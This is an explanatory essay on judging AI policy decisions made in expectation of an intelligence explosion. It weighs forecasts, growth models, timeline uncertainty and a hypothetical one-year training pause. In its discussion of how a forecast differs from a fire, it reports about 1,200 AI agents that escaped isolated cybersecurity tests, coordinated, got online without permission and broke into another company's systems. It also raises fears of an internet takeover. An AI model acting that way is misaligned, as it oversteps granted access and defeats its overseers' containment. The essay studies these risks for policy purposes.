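# The Ethics of Urgency in AI Policy: Judging Decisions Made in Expectation of an Intelligence Explosion

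## What an intelligence explosion is and why people argue from urgency

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems building better AI systems. It remains a forecast, but many people who build AI or shape AI policy take it seriously, and some expect the process to begin within a few years. They think it could produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, before laws and institutions have time to adjust.

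People who share this expectation disagree about what to do. Some want to build AI sooner, some want to slow it down or stop it, and some would set ordinary procedures aside because they take too long. All of them argue from urgency, which means they treat the shortage of time as itself a reason to act, to act differently, or to set a rule aside.

The first argument from urgency was for speed, and it is as old as the phrase "intelligence explosion". I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better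 machines, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, uses the Cold War to explain why Good's sentence says "early". On his account, Good thought that people could no longer solve the problems of the arms race, pollution and war, and that only better thinking could save them. Barrat also restores a condition that most quotations of Good leave out. The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good reversed himself in a 1998 biographical note for an award. He now suspected that the word "survival" in his sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. He still believed in the explosion, so that forecast alone cannot have determined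 whether he thought people should hurry.

### From research assistant to research workforce

Good (1962) sketched the mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, three years before his famous paper. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one that matched a baby, then, for a little more money, one that matched the baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. The modern account starts with AI systems that already work inside research companies and proceeds gradually.

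At first, AI only assists. A researcher picks the question and designs the experiment, and the AI system writes some of the code. The gain is limited because the researcher still sets the pace. Later, AI systems take over whole tasks while people direct and check. The leading companies are now somewhere in this second stage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI systems did on their own, with people supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

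In the last stage, AI systems do nearly everything, including choosing which ideas to try. A company can then expand its research staff by running more copies of a model. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

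This workforce then builds a better model, which makes the workforce larger and more capable, and the cycle repeats. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Software improvements matter most in the near term because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while better chips must first be made in factories. Older technologies also had feedback loops (good chips run the tools used to design better chips), but people still did most of the work in each cycle.

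Whether the loop speeds up or peters out depends on how much a given increase in research effort improves AI performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but the second manages only a factor of 1.5 and later ones manage less, progress speeds up at first and then slows. Economists track this with a quantity r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, meaning that doubling effort more than doubles performance, and slows if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from past AI research that put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

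Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not drive an explosion if those experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, though nobody knows whether they must. Training data may run short in fields where feedback is slow, some tasks may resist automation, and a single large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They judge that productivity gains so far have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably getting close. The mechanism is coherent and its early stages are visible, but the claim that progress will run away is still an extrapolation.

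### A century in a decade

Faster AI research would matter more if its effects extended beyond AI. The best-known estimate of these wider effects comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which argues that AI will probably drive as much technological progress in less than ten years as the world would make in a hundred at its recent rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability fell about tenfold a year and the stock of computing power for running models grew about 2.5-fold, so the research effort that AI systems could supply grew about 25-fold. Their argument does not depend on that pace lasting. They think AI systems will probably match human researchers collectively within two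 decades. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing after that point, no software feedback loop takes hold, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year, which still multiplies it by about ten million over ten years.

How large an increase would a century in a decade take? They answer with a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which MacAskill and Moorhouse set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's efforts when they work at the same time. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for new ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. With research effort growing at 4% a year, the model gives steady technological growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. To make that ten times faster, they first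 raise research effort about 21.5-fold, which lifts growth to the new rate at once. Effort must then grow by 40% a year to hold it there, which over ten years multiplies it by a further 29. Together, the two steps multiply research effort by a little over 600. A ten-million-fold increase is far larger, and in the model it produces over three hundred years of progress.

An obvious objection is that research takes more than thinking. Drug trials can't be rushed, and laboratories need equipment and staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged, and that abundant thinking would make each physical experiment more useful. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to cover such obstacles, though that allowance is an assumption nobody has measured.

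MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a more serious difficulty in their footnotes. If most research cannot be split among ever more workers, each doubling of effort adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. The ten-million-fold increase then produces growth of 19.6% a year, not far above the 15% that would count as a tenfold speed-up in that version of the model. They concede that the case then "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how far research can run in parallel. It depends less than one might expect on an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, since the conservative scenario has no software feedback loop, and they give such a loop only about even odds of accelerating progress. The estimate also assumes no collective decision to slow down, which is one of the choices in dispute.

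### How a forecast differs from a fire

Rapid technological change becomes a moral problem because people and institutions do not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 running ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would naturally call such a world an emergency, and the label matters because people use emergencies to excuse broken promises and governments use them to justify unusual powers.

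Tanguay-Renaud (2009), in *Making Sense of ‘Public’ Emergencies*, argues that an emergency involves both a risk of significant harm and a need to act urgently to avert or reduce it. Even a grave harm is not an emergency if people can deal with it at leisure. Tanguay-Renaud adds that the facts of a situation determine whether it is an emergency, whatever legal definitions or government statements say. An emergency claim, the public assertion that a situation is an emergency, can therefore be false.

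An expected intelligence explosion plausibly has the first feature. Chan and colleagues list loss of control over AI systems, new biological and cyber attacks, and the collapse of checks on political power. The second feature is harder to establish, since the worst of these harms may be years away. The best argument for it is that legal and physical safeguards can take years to build, so a government that waits for clear signs may start too late. Similarly, Tanguay-Renaud recalls that years of neglected levee maintenance contributed to the disaster when Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005. Repairs had been pressing for a long time, although on any given day they could have waited until the next.

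The case for an intelligence explosion rests on inference from early evidence, whereas people can see a fire or flood in progress. In one alarming case in 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI, each meant to complete a cybersecurity test in isolation, coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, treats this as a warning. He accepts that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The step from the observed break-in to catastrophe is still a prediction.

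The date is also uncertain. In 1962 Good guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". He was wrong by decades, but he had nothing like today's measurements, and how much weight current timelines deserve is a separate question. The date matters here because the need for haste depends on it. Ordinary legislation may well come too late if the explosion is two years away, but fifteen years would leave time for several rounds of legislation and for correcting mistakes, and a hasty measure could then do needless damage.

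Some of the people raising the alarm work at the companies developing AI. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among Chan's co-authors, and Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. These people can see evidence that outsiders cannot, because much of the data on automated AI research exists only inside the companies. They also have money and influence at stake in how governments respond, and they are helping to produce what they warn about. Amodei replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and that careful builders can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practice. He may be right, but his answer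 depends on what rivals would do if his company held back, a question that hardly arises in an emergency such as a house fire.

### Three arguments from urgency

The argument for building faster starts from people who are dying now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient, but the disease eventually will, and it could do so during any month of waiting. Good wanted speed for the sake of the species, whereas Bostrom argues for it here from a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. Even so, his models sometimes recommend waiting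 for safer methods.

The argument for slowing or stopping AI development starts from irreversible harm. A society can usually learn from a failed technology and try again, but not after human extinction or after losing control of systems it cannot switch off. If that danger is close, the time to act is before such systems exist. People who accept this argument still disagree about how far to go. Amodei favours pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose position Bostrom summarises and opposes, call for a global ban. Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how long safety research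 needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

The argument for suspending ordinary procedure starts from the slowness of institutions. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from the pandemic. A key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because the regulator had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If AI can change the world in a month, the argument goes, officials do not have time for notice periods, consultations and votes.

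None of these writers goes that far. Chan and colleagues agree that an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, but they conclude that governments should prepare their measures in advance and learn to respond faster. Anyone who wants to suspend procedures because they are slow also has to argue that no faster lawful procedure is available and that the skipped steps were doing little good. An official could use the same argument to approve a data centre or to shut one down.

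### The test case: a one-year delay

These arguments are easier to judge when applied to a single proposal. Suppose that for one year no company may train an AI model more capable than today's. Companies may still sell and use their existing models, and researchers may still study them. The proposal does not specify who would impose the delay or how it would be enforced.

Nobody has tried this, but one company has done something similar on a smaller scale. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model. The delay applies only to Anthropic, which chose it freely.

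The argument from urgency for the one-year delay is that the dangerous period is close and that a year now is worth more than a year later. The main premise comes from Amodei, who argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so safety researchers could use extra time well if they get it before models reach critical levels of capability. Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a pause. His premise supports gaining time, but not necessarily through a year-long stop.

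The argument from urgency against a one-year pause on more capable training runs is that the lost time cannot be recovered. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people will die during that year. If superintelligence would have saved them, or the people who die in a later year because it arrives late, then the pause would lead to deaths on the scale of a world war. The figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the pause postpones cures by a full year, that the cures would reach everyone at once, and that the superintelligence would not kill the people it could have cured.

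## How much weight a forecast of rapid change deserves

Both arguments about the one-year delay depend on when an intelligence explosion would come. The delay would stop companies just before they train the models that matter if the explosion is due in 2027, but would come eleven years too early if it is due in 2038. Toby Ord, who studies AI governance at Oxford, argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to determine the date, and he asks how people who admit this should plan.

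In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, Ord gives his timeline, or forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people in all areas.) His forecast is for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress. His median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. If he splits the remaining 20% evenly between the two ends, the interval implies roughly a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years. A minister who looks only at the median will miss that chance and think there is a decade to spare.

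### Deciding with a spread of dates

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord gives the example of an Italian town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, others in ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the town only writes the plan and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. The town should do both. If it averaged the experts' estimates and prepared for an eruption in five or six years, it would have no evacuation plan next year.

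Sometimes a government can't do both and must decide whether to adopt one particular measure. Suppose the measure costs 1, in whatever unit suits the case. It gains 10 if the change comes within two years, and costs a further 4 if it does not. If p is the chance of early change, then

expected net gain = 10p − 4(1 − p) − 1 = 14p − 5

This is positive when p is above 5/14, or about 36%. So the government can be right to act even if it thinks early change is less likely than not. But if it puts the chance at 20%, the measure is not worth taking, even if the early case is frightening.

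More generally, the chance needed is (cost now + further cost if late) ÷ (gain if early + further cost if late). Changing the numbers moves the threshold a long way:

| Measure | Cost now | Gain if early | Further cost if late | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 10 | 4 | 36% |
| Easy to undo | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Averts a far greater harm | 1 | 100 | 4 | 5% |
| Works only half the time | 1 | 5 | 4 | 56% |
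| Very hard to undo | 1 | 10 | 20 | 70% |

A low probability of rapid change is enough to justify a measure that is easy to reverse or that averts a very large harm. (Tiny chances of vast harm raise separate problems, which belong under the choice of a rule of precaution.) One easily reversed measure is a proposal from Chan and colleagues that AI companies report standard figures on how far they have automated their own research. A government could easily repeal the rule, and the figures would improve the forecast.

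A law's speed also matters, because one that takes three years to pass and enforce gains nothing if the change comes in two. With a gain of zero, the original example would need a probability of 125%, so no forecast of early change could justify the law.

### Acting as if time is short

Some people think they can skip this calculation and act as if time is short even if it probably isn't. They argue that what anyone does this year matters little if there is plenty of time, because others will join the effort, better evidence will arrive and people can correct their mistakes. Each contribution counts for more if time is short, because few people are at work and little is ready.

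Ord agrees that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it targets the period when society is least prepared. But whether to favor that work still depends on the probability of early change. If quick work helps only when change comes early, and slow work only when it comes late, then quick work is the better choice only if the ratio of its payoff to that of slow work exceeds the odds against early change. At a 10% chance of early change, its payoff must be more than nine times as large. At 36% it must be more than about 1.8 times as large, and at 50% any advantage is enough.

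Influence can also shrink as the time left gets shorter. A legislature can do very little about a change that is three months away. Ord gives the example of a European alternative to the American AI companies, which would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but might be the most important project of all if it were ten years away. He makes a similar calculation for individuals. A five-year project might lose half its expected value because AI could arrive first, but if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick project, it is still five times better.

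Acting as if time is short also means ignoring the further harm done if the change comes later than expected, which can be large. Part of that harm is lost credibility. If an expert names a year and it passes without the predicted change, people have reason to discount the next warning, which may be correct. Careful forecasters run this risk too. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which superintelligence arrives during 2027. That was their single most likely year, but their medians were later, and seven months after publication they added a note to prevent misunderstandings.

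Haste can also produce poor laws. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies track pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and use it to inform shared safety standards. He has in mind voluntary limits based on loss together with other measurements, but a legislature in a hurry might write a loss figure alone into law. Such a law could miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities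 for pacing the frontier*. The law would therefore not have prevented the improvement, and it would have given companies a reason to rely more on training it didn't cover.

People who are certain that time is short won't start work that takes years, such as negotiating treaties, developing new research fields or building senior careers in government. Ord also worries that they will give up their principles to please whichever politicians or companies are most powerful at the time. He proposes a division of labour in which society as a whole prepares for every plausible timeline, but individuals can specialise. He thinks someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it.

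### What the evidence of 2026 measures

The most influential evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on a combined index of benchmarks grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure for all developers together was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

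The estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. It is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

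Anthropic's jump in late 2025 may instead be a delayed benefit of reasoning models, which use large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning models in 2024. The two jumps look much the same, and AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* partly supports this explanation. Three of its four measures show faster progress from around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth shows no acceleration, possibly because it tests models under tight constraints that recent training has not focused on.

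METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the late-2025 acceleration, so the disagreement is partly about how much AI contributed. The disagreement matters because a one-off doubling leaves progress fast but steady, whereas a doubling caused by AI research assistants could lead to another. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

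METR's report was the main reason for the sharpest recent change in a published timeline, which appeared in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

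Lifland and his co-authors reach these dates in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration, gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. They also ran their older simulation model and kept only the runs that matched METR's findings, which gave a median of February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but several depend on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They published quickly, warned of possible errors in the modelling, and assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

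Their record is a reason for wide error bars. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved one forecaster's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and slightly more confidence. Even the forecasters' most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, the speed-up they now take METR to have found. *AI 2027* had at first looked too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found measurable progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. By November, the forecasters judged the speed-up from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario. Other people's views have swung as well. In *What the hell happened with AGI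 timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that opinion turned again before he could publish a video he had recorded on why experts' timelines had lengthened.

Pretraining loss provides a separate line of evidence. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. These figures don't show that AI capability is growing seven times as fast, because they come from one company and one kind of text and leave out reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no matching acceleration.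 METR hypothesises that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

The cause of the fall is also disputed. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the steep stretch would end when that backlog of research ran out. It would be a mistake to treat the seven-fold figure as a measurement of recursive self-improvement.

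Anthropic estimated, from ratings by its own models, that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. That figure measures AI's share of the work, not how much faster the work went. If AI did its 26% instantly and people still had to do the rest one step after another, a project would take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The real effect could be smaller if AI takes the easy tasks, or larger if cheap AI labour lets the company run experiments it would otherwise have skipped. The steep rise in AI's share since March is more informative than the August level.

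The September paper by Chan and colleagues estimates that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimate comes from a short calculation, which assumes that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so that nine doublings take about 17 months. The 76% depends on r, the returns to research effort, and estimates of r are imprecise. In two of the three areas of AI research cited, the 90% interval for r extends below the critical value of 1, in one case to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains credited to better software may have come from bigger computers.

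In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. This seems the right reading of the year's evidence as a whole, because the measurements mostly concern how close full automation is, and nobody can yet observe what comes after it.

### What remains of the sceptics' case

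In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people, arguing that it relies on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas get harder to find, and sustaining the growth in the density of transistors on computer chips now takes about eighteen times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s. A single slow step can hold up a whole process, and growth eventually meets physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he finds that its leading philosophical defenders have not supplied it.

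His complaint about evidence is now the most dated. Defenders in 2024 had to argue largely from general principles, but they can now cite a measured acceleration that METR attributes mostly to AI. The argument from slow steps is weaker too. Davidson notes that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace without hitting a shortage of computing power, which rules out the strictest versions of that argument. A shortage could still slow progress later. A related worry is that progress would stall if computing power stopped growing, because some new methods help only in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, judges this effect small, but his judgement depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress.

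Thorstad's point about ideas is a claim about the value of r, and the intervals in Chan's paper are wide enough that he could be right. But he is arguing against an intelligence explosion. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 even if progress then flattened out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative route to a century of progress in a decade doesn't require a software feedback loop.

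In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from getting people to use those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because risky uses need proof of safety. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they want governments to build resilience to many kinds of harm instead of relying on a forecast of superintelligence.

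The premise that adoption will be slow no longer holds inside AI companies. Anthropic did not have to persuade cautious customers before using its own model, and AI was soon writing most of its code. Elsewhere the premise is still plausible. Wiblin counts the gap between tidy tasks and messy real work among the biggest open questions in forecasting, and describes researchers trying to measure it by having AI manage a real café and a shop. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who might need anything from six months to twenty years to do a senior job well.

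Automated AI research and a transformed economy could therefore be many years apart. Someone planning for mass unemployment may have more time to prepare than someone worried about losing control of AI systems, because those systems can do harm without being widely adopted. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents did not depend on hospitals or law firms adopting them.

### Signs that a forecast has gone wrong

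Ord's interview lists 14 mistakes people make about timelines. The list is a useful checklist for arguments from urgency, because a reader can detect each mistake in an argument that makes it.

An argument for rapid change is weak if it extends a trend without saying what level AI would have to reach, or if it treats the latest benchmark as the last one AI has to pass. Chan and colleagues note that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continues, AI would be able to complete projects of several months by mid-2028. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit that nobody knows what task length would show that AI can replace human programmers, or whether any length would. People also assume that inputs will keep growing at the same rate, but some past growth in computing power came from switching existing chip capacity to AI, which companies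 can't keep doing indefinitely. People also treat AI research as just programming, or as hill-climbing, in which researchers make small changes and keep whatever helps. If research also takes rare conceptual breakthroughs, progress in coding is a poor guide to when an intelligence explosion would happen.

Other mistakes come from loose wording. A forecaster says that AI *could* automate research by 2028, and a few pages later the planners assume that it *will*. Experts may also use the same word for events that could happen years apart, such as the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in a laboratory, AI that beats experts at everything, and AI that could take over the world. Ord also warns against equating intelligence with practical capability, assuming that all abilities arrive together, and trusting a model because its answers sound impressive.

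The remaining mistakes concern uncertainty. People quote a single date without error bars, or dismiss the experts who disagree. They choose the plan they are least likely to regret when another would do more good, perhaps because they dread having a long project made obsolete. Officials tend to make the opposite error, treating uncertainty as permission to carry on as usual. Ord considers this the bigger problem, and thinks governments still give far too little weight to the possibility that AI arrives soon.

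### What the forecasts imply for the one-year delay

A supporter of the delay first has to say which event it is meant to precede. One possibility is AI outperforming experts at nearly everything, which Lifland and his colleagues give a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028. Ord's interval implies about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, though that is a somewhat different and probably more demanding event. He gave his interview four months before METR's report and may have changed his mind since. Someone who gives the two views equal weight would put the chance at roughly 30%.

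That rough figure is below the 36% in the original example but well above the 14% for a measure that is easy to undo. Whether the delay is justified therefore depends more on how much harm it would do if it came too early, and how reliably it would end after a year, than on a more exact date for the explosion. If the case for a delay holds only under the highest forecasts, the evidence does not justify the harm the delay could do. But saying only that an explosion is unlikely does not refute the case, because a 30% chance can be enough.

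The forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown, so if governments imposed the delay and no explosion had come by 2028, that would not show that the forecasters were wrong. Supporters of the delay should therefore say beforehand what would change their minds. One useful test is the value of r, which researchers could estimate better if companies disclosed how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Companies could disclose this during a year without larger models, and an estimate of r clearly below 1 would weaken the case for a second year.

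## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of haste

People who agree on when an intelligence explosion is likely can still disagree about a one-year delay, because they disagree about whose lives to count. Even a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth a long wait if future generations count. If only people alive today count, a delay has to reduce the risk enough to make up for the people who die during the wait. Bostrom did the first calculation in 2003 and the second in 2026, and reached different conclusions about delay.

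### If future people count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each could one day support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion possible lives. For utilitarians who want to maximize total well-being and count possible people as fully as existing ones, no cause seems better than speeding up technology.

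But the same reasoning favours safety even more, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years gives up at most 1% of what humanity could have. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of the same future, so it is worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one chance in a billion.

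That figure leaves out other threats that could wipe out humanity during a delay, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Suppose these threats carry a 10% risk of extinction per century, or about 0.1% a year, and superintelligence would remove that risk. A one-year delay would then have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, even for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. That is a much larger reduction than one in a billion, though many people who worry about AI would think a year of safety research could achieve it.

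The 2003 paper also anticipates the argument for speed. On a person-affecting view, Bostrom wrote, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people who exist, by perhaps 40 years each. That would be a vast disaster, but it would not outweigh every other concern. If new technology might let some people now alive live for an extremely long time, they could miss that chance by dying in a catastrophe or by dying of old age before the technology arrives. Someone who holds this view therefore has to trade safety against speed, and the 2026 paper analyzes how to make that tradeoff.

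### If only people alive today count

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already made a blunter form of the argument in a 2023 manifesto. He claimed that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and he called such deaths a form of murder. He did not calculate how much risk would be worth accepting to prevent them.

Bostrom does. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it then gives people more expected years than never launching it if

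(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below 97%.

The general version allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m1 the rate after it, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate m, life expectancy is 1 ÷ m, so launching is better than never launching if (1 − x) × q1 ÷ m1 is greater than q0 ÷ m0. Rearranging gives

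x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumption that success would give people an average of 1,400 years. If success gave them an average of 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

The 97% limit also depends on failure meaning a quick death. An AI that worked as intended for a few powerful people might leave everyone else alive but permanently oppressed. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, the limit would fall to 49%. Nobody knows how likely such an outcome is, but leaving it out makes the gamble look better.

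The 97% limit comes from comparing launching now with never launching, an option few people propose. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban with no end date, seem on Bostrom's reading to favour building superintelligence eventually. Someone deciding on a one-year delay needs instead to compare launching now with launching a year later, when the risk may be lower.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, the heart patient can wait for a safer operation. Safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate r, so a launch at time t carries a risk of p0 × e^(−rt), where p0 is the risk today. Meanwhile people keep dying at the rate m0. The expected years of life for someone alive today are

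E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−r·t)) ÷ m1

The part before the plus sign is the number of years people live before the launch. The part after it is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

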